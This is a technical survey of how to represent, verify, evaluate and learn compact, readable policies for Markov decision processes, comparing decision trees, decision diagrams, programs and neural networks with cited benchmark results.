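In Randour's example, an agent has to reach the point (0, 0) on a square grid whose coordinates run from −d to d. A table needs (2d + 1)² rows, which is about four million for d = 1,000. A decision tree, in which each inner node tests the state and each leaf gives an action, needs only three tests:

1. If x is above 0, go left.
2. Otherwise, if x is below 0, go right.
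3. Otherwise, go down if y is above 0 and up if it is not.

The tree stays the same however large the grid is, even if it is infinite.

Call this policy "x first". Another policy, "larger first", moves along whichever coordinate is further from 0, or horizontally if they are equally far. Both take |x| + |y| steps, the minimum. Two of the four moves are optimal in every cell where neither coordinate is 0. There are 4d² such cells, so for d = 1,000 the grid has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ optimal policies. There are far fewer short texts than that, so in any notation almost all of these policies take close to four million bits to write down. An algorithm that breaks ties at random will almost certainly return one that takes about that many bits.

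### Six notations

The table gives the size of the two regular policies for d = 1,000.

| Notation | x first | Larger first | What makes it long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 4,004,001 rows | 4,004,001 rows | Many states |
| Decision tree that compares one coordinate with a constant | 3 tests | At least 3,999 tests | Slanted boundaries, repeated parts |
| Binary decision diagram | At most 22 tests | At least 1,999 tests if x comes before y | Related bits far apart in the order |
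| Mealy machine | 1 memory state, 4,004,001 actions | 1 memory state, 4,004,001 actions | Many observations, counting |
| Program | 3 tests | 3 tests | No pattern |
| Neural network | 4 nonzero weights | 4 nonzero weights | Many linear pieces in few layers |

Planners have written policies as decision trees since the early 1990s, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* recounts. If each test compares one coordinate with a constant, each leaf covers a rectangle of cells. "Larger first" has diagonal boundaries, so the tree needs many small rectangles to follow them. "Left" applies at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, but no two of these cells can share a leaf. For example, a rectangle containing (1, 1) and (2, 2) also contains (1, 2), where the policy goes down. "Left" therefore needs at least 1,000 leaves, and so does each of the other three moves.

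A binary decision diagram (BDD) tests single bits in the same order on every path and stores identical parts only once, which can make it much smaller than a tree. Suppose an agent must press a button exactly when an odd number of lamps are lit. With 30 lamps, a tree that tests one lamp at a time needs over a billion leaves, because changing any lamp changes the answer. A BDD needs 59 tests in total, because at each lamp it only has to distinguish an odd count so far from an even one.

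The fixed order of tests can also make a BDD long. For "larger first", a BDD that tests all the bits of x before any bit of y needs a separate node for almost every value of x, because the right response to y depends on that value. If the bits of x and y alternate, the size grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Finding the best order is hard in general.

A Mealy machine briefly describes how a policy depends on the past, but it doesn't shorten the description of how the policy responds to the current state. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, point out that a drawing of such a machine can look simple and still leave out most of the policy. Each node represents a whole table of actions, and each arrow may represent more observations than anyone could list, so a reader cannot tell why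 the policy switches from one node to another. Azeem and colleagues replace the action tables and arrow labels with decision trees, without changing the policy's behaviour.

Circuits shorten the description of a policy's memory, because n bits can represent 2ⁿ memory states. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) builds Mealy machines and circuits from logical specifications. In one example, a system must grant each request one step after it arrives and grant nothing otherwise. The Mealy machine needs two memory states, which the circuit stores in one bit. For larger machines, the choice of bit string for each memory state can change the circuit's size drastically, so the tool tries several configurations and keeps the smallest result.

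A program can express both grid policies with three tests and can also use loops and counters. Randour considers programs inherently understandable because they are close to real code, but notes that existing methods tie them closely to the format of the user's description of the environment.

A neural network can be just as short here. If it scores "left" as x, "right" as −x, "down" as y and "up" as −y, choosing the action with the highest score gives "larger first". Multiplying the two x scores by 1,001 gives "x first". Trained networks, such as the one that steers the fish-like robot, are rarely this simple, and their individual weights usually have no obvious meaning.

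### Smaller trees with harder tests

A tree for "larger first" also needs only three tests if each can compare |x| with |y| instead of a coordinate with a constant. This makes the tree smaller but each test harder to read. At the extreme, a single test could contain the whole policy, and the tree would have only two leaves but be no easier to understand. Randour calls balancing tree size against the readability of the tests a key design challenge. Counting nodes is therefore a fair way to compare trees only if they use similar tests.

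*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, shows how much a decision tree's size depends on its tests and on the choice of policy. A model checker is a program that computes exact probabilities and expected rewards in an MDP. In the tutorial's example, a player has to choose which kind of fruit to pick. The default decision tree for Storm's policy has 15 layers because its tests are unsuitable and the policy breaks ties in arbitrary ways that a tree cannot compress. Fixing only one of these problems isn't enough. A second tool found a small tree within a minute when it could use tests of the form "this kind has the most fruit left" and could choose among good policies. The tree picks whichever kind has the most fruit left, the same idea as "larger first".

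In the tutorial, a person added the suitable tests by hand, and *dtControl 2.0* (2021) lets experts supply algebraic formulas through an interface. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work by extracting tests from the model's source code, using the conditions under which each transition can happen.

### Measured sizes

*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) compares decision trees, BDDs and predicate decision diagrams on 25 policies produced by verification and control tools. A predicate decision diagram uses the tests from a decision tree but merges identical parts, as a BDD does. The table gives the number of tests each notation needs for five of the policies.

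| Policy | States | BDD | Tree | Predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo ring | 104,892 | 48,765 | 934 | 970 |
| Ten rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| Blocks World | 1,124 | 4,043 | 617 | 796 |
| Mutual exclusion | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

Trees were smaller than BDDs for 20 of the 25 policies, and 73% smaller on average. BDDs split numbers into bits, which explains much of this gap. For Blocks World, the BDD is more than three times as long as the list of states. Predicate diagrams were 16% smaller than trees on average, but most of this advantage comes from the ten-room policy, and on many of the others the two were almost equal. Merging matters most for the ten-room policy because 211 of the 344 nodes in its predicate diagram have more than one incoming arrow, and a tree must repeat the part below each of them.

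None of these notations makes the mutual exclusion policy readable. In this benchmark, five processes compete for a shared resource, and the goal is for process 1 to reach a certain point on its way to using it. The measured sizes are for one particular optimal policy. Kinská and colleagues' tool, which may choose a different policy, found an optimal tree with a single node. The tree moves process 1 to stage 2 of the protocol whenever it is at stage 1, and otherwise picks an available action at random. An exact copy of the policy Storm returned takes 171,373 nodes, counting leaves.

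Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, distinguish between mapping a given policy to a small tree and synthesising the best policy that a small tree can express. In their example of a slippery maze, the only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree's policy avoids a staircase-shaped corner and acts badly only inside it, where the agent rarely goes. On other models, they found optimal trees of depth 2 even though no tree of depth 5 could express the optimal policy that Storm computed.

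Giving up a little performance can make trees even smaller. For a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. For a consensus protocol, they found a tree with 10 tests, about 38 times smaller than the one from an earlier version of dtControl. The 10-test tree scored above 0.93 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimum scores 1.

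Kinská and colleagues let the user choose the largest acceptable loss, ε, in advance. They first remove states where the choice doesn't matter, either because the agent never gets there or because every choice leads to nearly the same result. On average, fewer than 1% of the states remain. They then build a tree, remove nodes with little influence, and use Storm to check that the result is still within ε of the optimum. In their example, a robot on a hillside slides south 10% of the time and has to avoid obstacles. A tree that exactly copies one optimal policy has 33 nodes, and another optimal tree has 21. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down.

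They counted a tree as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes, which means at most eight leaves. Their best trees met this limit on 15 of 38 benchmarks with ε = 0, on 28 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and on 30 with ε = 0.01. The increase from 15 to 28 is partly due to limited numerical precision, which caused the policy that Storm returned as optimal to fail a second check on ten benchmarks. The tool therefore produced no tree for ε = 0 on those benchmarks.

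With ε = 0.01, 18 of the trees had a single node. These results depend partly on the objective and partly on a convention. In one protocol, processes pass tokens around until only one is left, which happens with probability 1 whatever the agent does. An exact copy of one policy for it has 1,317 nodes, none of which affects that probability. By convention, if a tree recommends an unavailable action, the agent picks an available one at random. The tree then doesn't have to describe which actions are available, but whoever runs it needs that information from elsewhere. Even so, one consensus protocol with 43,136 states needs 435 nodes at ε = 0.01.

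### Can a person read it?

Inspecting a policy can mean reading it, or using a tool to verify some property of it or compute its value. A notation can be good for one of these and bad for another.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes two kinds of readability. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand in a reasonable time, and decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts. Someone could work out a single action from a balanced tree with a million leaves in only 20 tests, but nobody could read the whole tree. BDDs are worse in both respects, because checking whether a temperature is at most 19 takes at least five tests of single bits, none of which means anything alone.

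Most of the evidence about readability is indirect. Kinská and colleagues measured node counts and running times, and they acknowledge that comprehension also depends on how complicated the tests are. For a protocol in which two stations share a communication line, their tree has five nodes, compared with 125 for an exact copy of one policy. But to understand the tree, a reader has to know that a test such as "s₁ ≤ 1" means station 1 is in its initial or transmitting phase. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging nodes reduces mental effort, as avoiding duplicate code does for programmers, but they measured only how many nodes were merged. A reader may also find a diagram with many crossing arrows harder to follow than a slightly larger tree.

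Azeem and colleagues tried a more direct test. They took finite-memory policies from existing tools, rewrote them with trees, and asked themselves whether they had reached an "aha, now I see" moment. One example is a mouse in a maze that can see only which neighbouring cells are open. From the trees, they could read off complete rules in English, such as when the policy moves south and when it turns east, then north, then west. But they understood the behaviour only after working out by hand that the policy was going in circles. They could not get this far from the original tables.

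This test distinguishes knowing every rule from understanding what the rules do over time, which node counts do not. It is weak evidence of how much trees help, because the judges had designed the notation, knew the models, and did not compare themselves with readers who saw only the tables. A stronger experiment would give each new reader one version of a policy, ask them to predict its actions or find a planted error, and record their accuracy and time.

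Shortening a policy can also remove what an inspector is looking for. The robot's five-node tree is easy to read because it leaves out rare situations, but it sends the robot up instead of right, which risks sliding into an obstacle. The limit of 0.001 covers this risk because the objective is to reach the goal without hitting an obstacle. If the objective had counted only arrivals at the goal, the same limit would give little information about what happens on runs that fail.

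### Can a tool verify a property?

Some properties concern only the policy, such as whether it ever goes right when x is positive. In a tree with simple tests, a tool can check whether the conditions on the path to each leaf marked "right" allow a positive x. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree. Two BDDs with the same variable order represent the same function only if they are identical, so two versions of a policy are easy to compare. A tool can answer the same questions from a table, but only by going through every row.

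Predicate diagrams require an extra step because their tests can depend on each other. For example, no state can follow a path that requires x to be above 2 and later requires x not to be above 0. Reordering the tests creates many such paths, and Chakraborty and colleagues use an automated solver to remove them. For the mutual exclusion policy, this reduced the diagram from 496,033 tests to 73,139. Without this step, a reader would spend most of their time on cases that cannot occur.

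The same question is hard in the worst case for neural networks. A network of ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so it can evaluate any logical formula on its inputs and press a button only if the formula is true. Deciding whether it ever presses the button is then as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Programs with loops and unlimited counters are even harder to check, because no algorithm can decide in general whether they ever reach a given line. These are worst-case results, so individual policies in either notation can still be easy to check, such as a network with four weights.

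Other properties depend on the environment. Reading the robot's tree isn't enough to tell whether it ever hits an obstacle, because that also depends on how the robot slides. A tool has to analyse the policy and the environment together. For a finite-state controller, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses the product of the environment and the controller's memory, which is a Markov chain because the policy chooses every action.

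### Can a tool compute its value?

The value of a policy is calculated from the same product. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) expresses it as a set of linear equations with one unknown for each pair of a memory state and an environment state. The two-state patrol policy in the three-cell corridor gives six equations. The length of the policy affects the time needed to write the equations, but their number depends mostly on the environment.

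A short policy in a large environment can therefore be hard to evaluate. In the ring of computers, "always reboot computer 1" is a complete policy. With 50 computers, the direct method has 2⁵⁰ unknowns, about 10¹⁵, because each computer's chance of failing depends on the state of its neighbour. A better notation for the policy doesn't help, since the policy is already one line long. A cleverer method may exploit the structure of a particular environment, but Liberatore's result that evaluating a small policy is PP-complete suggests no efficient method works for all factored MDPs.

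Computing time also limits how far a tool can shorten a policy. Kinská and colleagues re-evaluate the whole tree for each node they consider removing, so they do this only for trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

Sometimes a good policy keeps the agent in a small part of the environment. In one benchmark, a wireless network with 345,000 states, the agent can reach only 64 states under the policies that the tool considers. Such policies are easy to evaluate, but the tool found them by first solving the full model.

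Simulation avoids the equations. With 10,000 runs, a tool can estimate a probability with a standard error of at most 0.005, however many states there are. But if a disaster happens once in a million runs, 10,000 runs will miss it 99% of the time. Kinská and colleagues saw a related problem when they reimplemented a 2015 method that uses simulation to decide which states a tree should cover. Some of its trees lost more than ε because states that rarely or never appeared in the simulations affected the result.

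## Can a small policy be learned?

An agent can use simulated runs to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one. It estimates the value of every policy in a class and picks the one with the highest estimate. The number of runs this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so choosing from a class of short policies takes little data. In practice, searching through the class is usually harder than getting enough data.

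### How much data a short policy needs

In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng assume that the agent has a simulator, which returns a next state, a signal and a reward for any state and action. The agent has two actions and wants the best policy in a finite class Π of pure policies. Testing each policy on separate runs would take a number of runs proportional to |Π|, so Kearns and colleagues reuse the same runs for every policy. They build a trajectory tree, which starts at the initial state and contains one simulated outcome of each action there and after every later outcome, until discounting makes further rewards negligible. Each policy follows one path through the tree, so a single tree gives a sample of every policy's return.

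Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. For one policy, the returns on m trees are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average misses the policy's true value by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). The chance of missing for at least one policy in Π is at most |Π| times that, which is at most δ if

m ≥ [ln |Π| + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the best average is then within 2ε of the best policy in Π. There are 2ᵇ policies of b bits, so ln |Π| is about 0.69b, and each extra bit requires the same number of additional trees. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, learning a 100-bit policy takes about 15,000 trees, and learning a 1,000-bit policy takes about 140,000.

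Kearns and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite classes, using the VC dimension instead of ln |Π|. The VC dimension is the largest number of histories on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For policies that compare a weighted sum of the signals with a threshold, it equals the number of parameters.

Neither bound depends on the number of states. But both compare the chosen policy only with the best one in Π, which may itself be bad. They also count only trees, not nodes, and a complete tree of depth 44 has about 35 trillion nodes. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the branches that the policies under test visit, though the work then grows with the number of policies tested. *PEGASUS* (2013) fixes the simulator's random numbers in advance, so a policy tested on the same list of numbers always produces the same run. The number of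 lists needed also depends on the VC dimension, not on the number of states.

### Exploring without a simulator

Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of 30 binary choices, and the agent earns a reward only when it opens. A policy is a sequence of 30 bits, so the formula requires only about 5,200 trees. But each tree contains all of the roughly one billion sequences. An agent that must try sequences one at a time needs over 500 million attempts on average.

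*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) measures this difficulty by the "spanning capacity" of a class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at one step of any deterministic MDP. The amount of data needed scales with this number times log |Π|. The spanning capacity is at most |Π| and at most Aᴴ, for A actions and H steps. It is 2³⁰ for the lock policies, but it can be far smaller than |Π|. For example, with a million states there are a million policies that play "go" in one state and "wait" everywhere else, but with 30 steps they can reach at most 31 state-action pairs at any one step.

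Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the spanning capacity determines how much data an agent with a simulator needs in the worst case. If the agent can only run episodes from the start, a small spanning capacity is not enough for efficient learning, and Li adds a further condition on the policy class. Li also constructs environments in which every method that knows only a policy class needs an amount of data exponential in the horizon, although methods that learn value functions can do much better in such environments.

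### Why the search is hard

Even with plenty of data, the agent has to find the best policy among 2ᵇ candidates. Liberatore showed that finding a good circuit of bounded size is NP^PP-complete, which suggests that no method can do this efficiently in every factored MDP.

Programs are hard to search even when the environment is simple. A learning algorithm can improve a neural network by changing all its weights slightly in the direction that raises the reward, but a program's structure changes in jumps, so it has no such direction. For example, in the policy "go left up to cell 500, otherwise right", changing 500 to 501 affects one cell, but swapping "left" and "right" reverses the policy everywhere.

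*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) compares a direct search for a driving program with the paper's own method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. On an easy track, the direct search found a program that took 127 seconds per lap, about twice as long as the program from the paper's method. On a harder track, the direct search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish.

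### Imitating a neural policy

Verma and colleagues' method uses a neural network as a teacher. A person first writes a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. For the car, the sketch allows if-statements that choose among PID controllers, and leaves the conditions and gains open. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
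2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions, test each on the track, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and add to the data what the network would have done at each point.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shortest first. Fit their numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which models how the error depends on the numbers and tries promising values. Keep the program that is closest to the network.
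5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Imitation is easier than maximising reward because every action has a target. Step 3 is necessary because an imperfect program drifts into situations the network never encounters. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

The resulting program for the accelerator is three lines long and reads two of the 29 sensors. A PID controller moves the engine speed towards 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and towards 0.40 otherwise. The program took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easy track, compared with 54.3 for the network, and was 45% slower than the network on the harder one. Without any if-statements, the method lost only 0.04 seconds on the easy track and about six seconds on the harder one, so PID control accounts for most of the performance.

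A fixed teacher may drive in ways that no program in the language can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* therefore alternates between training a network that adds a small correction to the current program's output and searching for a new program that imitates the corrected policy. The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. In the last column, the policy is a regression tree instead of a program.

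| Track | Neural network | Program, fixed teacher | Program, alternating | Tree, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 109.8 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |
| Alpine 2 | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

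The alternating method has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from a simple hand-written PID controller that is slow (313 seconds on G-Track) but never crashes. When it started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

The paper also proves that, over T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program by at most a constant times σ√(1/T + ε) + β. Here σ and β are the noise and bias in the network's updates, and ε is the error in the imitation step. The proof assumes that the cost is convex, so a policy that averages the outputs of two others never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving violates this assumption, because averaging a policy that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a policy that hits the obstacle.

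### Searching programs directly

More recent work learns policies without a teacher. *Scheduling That Speaks* learns programs for job-shop scheduling. Each job is a list of operations that need particular machines, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. At each step, the program picks one of five standard rules, such as "shortest operation first". Its conditions are weighted sums of five features of the current state, such as the share of machines that are free. One learned program has two conditions, with six numbers each, and chooses among three rules.

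The search starts from a random program and creates variants by replacing a random part of it. It tunes the numbers in each variant by Bayesian optimisation, using only the length of the finished schedule as feedback. It then keeps the best program among the variants and the current one, and repeats.

The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, on two sets of benchmark problems.

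| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Learned program | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Neural network choosing among the same five rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Best neural method that builds schedules directly | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.02% | 3.9% |

Training a program took 22 minutes on average, compared with 70 minutes for the network that chose among the same rules. Training on 100 episodes instead of 10,000 took under a minute, and the programs were still better than this network, at 13.6% on the smaller problems. However, the method trains a new program for every problem, so the results show that it is a good way to search for one schedule, but not that a program trained on one problem would work on another.

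The paper's approximation theorem, mentioned earlier, bounds the loss of the best program of depth d by

(L_V + L_Q) cᵈ / (1 − γ).

It assumes that each condition creates regions whose diameter is smaller by a factor c < 1, and that the optimal values of states and actions change at rates of at most L_V and L_Q, respectively. An action that is optimal at one point of a small region is then nearly optimal throughout it, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the losses adding up over time.

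The bound is weak for the programs in the experiments, which have depth at most 4. With five summaries, four conditions that each halve a different coordinate leave regions with 63% of the original diameter. The theorem also assumes that the five summaries are the whole state, although two half-finished schedules can agree on all five and still need different decisions. It shows only that a good program exists, and the local search may not find it.

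### Optimising with a guarantee

A local search gives no information about how much better the programs it never tried might be. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *Constraint-Generation Policy Optimization (CGPO)*, provide this for policies of a fixed form with unknown numbers, such as "release a if the water level is between l and u, otherwise release b". They define a policy's error as the most that any sequence of actions could gain over it, from any starting state in a given set. Minimising this error involves infinitely many constraints, one for each start and action sequence. The method handles a few at a time:

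1. Choose the numbers that minimise the largest error over a short list of scenarios, each consisting of a start and an action sequence.
2. Find the scenario in which the resulting policy has the largest error, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat until the new scenario no longer matters.

In their example, a particle starts anywhere between 0 and 5 and has one move to reach 10. The policy moves it by b + ws, where s is its position. The list of scenarios first contains only a start at 0, and the optimiser returns b = 10 and w = 0. The worst case for this policy is a start at 5, where it overshoots by 5. With that scenario added, the optimiser returns b = 10 and w = −1. The policy "move by 10 − s" reaches 10 from every start, so the method stops.

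Both steps use solvers that can bound how far a solution is from the global optimum. If the method stops, its policy is the best in the class. It may never stop, but every round still bounds the lowest error that any policy in the class can achieve. Step 2 gives the current policy's true error, which is an upper bound, and Step 1 gives a lower bound because it uses only some of the constraints. Both bounds hold to within the solver's tolerance, which was 5% in the experiments.

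Randomness weakens the guarantee. Gimelfarb and colleagues consider only noise within a range that has probability 0.995 at each step, so over ten steps the guarantee holds with probability about 95%. The action sequence they compare the policy with may also depend on future noise, so a policy can have a positive error even if no policy without that knowledge could do better.

The method found very short policies. For an inventory problem, it found the policy "order 4 minus the current stock". For one of two connected reservoirs, it found a policy that releases 33.23 units if the level is between 65.06 and 100, and 1.08 units otherwise.

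The experiments covered only 6 to 10 time steps. Even if the dynamics and the policy are both linear, the state after T steps is a polynomial of degree T in the policy's unknown parameters. For the two reservoirs over ten steps, the final optimisation problem for one policy class had 1,200 binary and 7,133 continuous variables. A lap in the racing simulator takes far more steps, so this approach cannot yet replace imitation there.

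### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also propose the programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far and an evaluator scores the results. The model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, had to write a program that finds a path through a maze with few walls. After 21 rounds on 20 × 20 mazes, it had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that visits cells in order of their distance from the start. The program got the full score of 1.00 on these mazes and on 100 × 100 mazes. Neural policies with a learned memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

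The FunSearch result comes from a single run, compared with 30 for the neural policies, and the program and the neural policies did not solve quite the same task. The program uses breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of cells and jumps from one to another. A walking agent cannot do that, so the program is closer to a planner with a map or simulator than to a policy that acts step by step.

A language model may reduce the data needed to learn a program. In the data bound, we can give each program a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and allow it a share of δ in proportion to its weight. For a program of weight w, the bound then contains ln(1/w) in place of ln |Π|. If a language model supplies the weights, a familiar algorithm takes little data to learn even when its text is long. This holds only if the weights are fixed before the agent sees any data from the task.

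### Do short programs generalise better?

The data bound applies to new runs in the same environment. It does not cover a car that trains on one track and drives on another. If tracks were drawn at random, the bound would depend on the number of training tracks instead of the number of trees, and a single track would give no useful bound. The claim that programs carry over better to new environments therefore depends on experiments.

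The early results strongly favoured programs. Verma and colleagues' programs finished all four new tracks they were tested on, while the neural policies crashed on all four. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* tested all 20 ordered pairs of five tracks. The programs finished at least half of their runs on 10 pairs and the neural policies on 2, though the neural policies were faster on those 2.

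Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. They trained new neural policies with a reward that halved the weight on speed along the track. The table compares lap times, and the brackets show how many of the networks that learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program (2018) | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
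|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track 1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Most of the cautious networks that learned a training track could also drive the new ones, at about the same speed as the programs or faster. But only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track 1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so reliable training is still a problem.

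Rajabpour and colleagues also re-ran experiments on Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. An earlier study had trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids, where networks given the whole grid as input scored about 0. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network that observed only the neighbouring cells, as the programs did, and its own last action. It scored 1.00 on the large grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. In the fifth task, harvesting, the simple network's score fell from 0.59 on small grids to 0.04 on large ones, and the programs' score fell from 0.45 to 0. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in what the policies could observe.

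In a parking task, the car has to leave a space that is tighter in the test than in training. The programs' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

Programs still have a real advantage, because a good policy language builds in such restrictions from the start, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues chose the new reward and inputs after others had seen the networks fail. But a person also designed the language, and in the racing case that person already knew that PID controllers drive well. The experiments support the narrower claim that policies transfer better if they read few inputs and act cautiously. Such a policy can be a short program or a small network trained with the right inputs and reward.

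Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should have a clearer advantage on tasks that need a stack or a queue, because neural networks have difficulty learning such tasks from data. Their maze experiment, intended to illustrate this, is hard to interpret because the agent walks through the maze while the search jumps between positions. Experiments with pushdown reward machines give some support, but a person supplied the stack, so they do not show that a learning algorithm would find a program that uses one.
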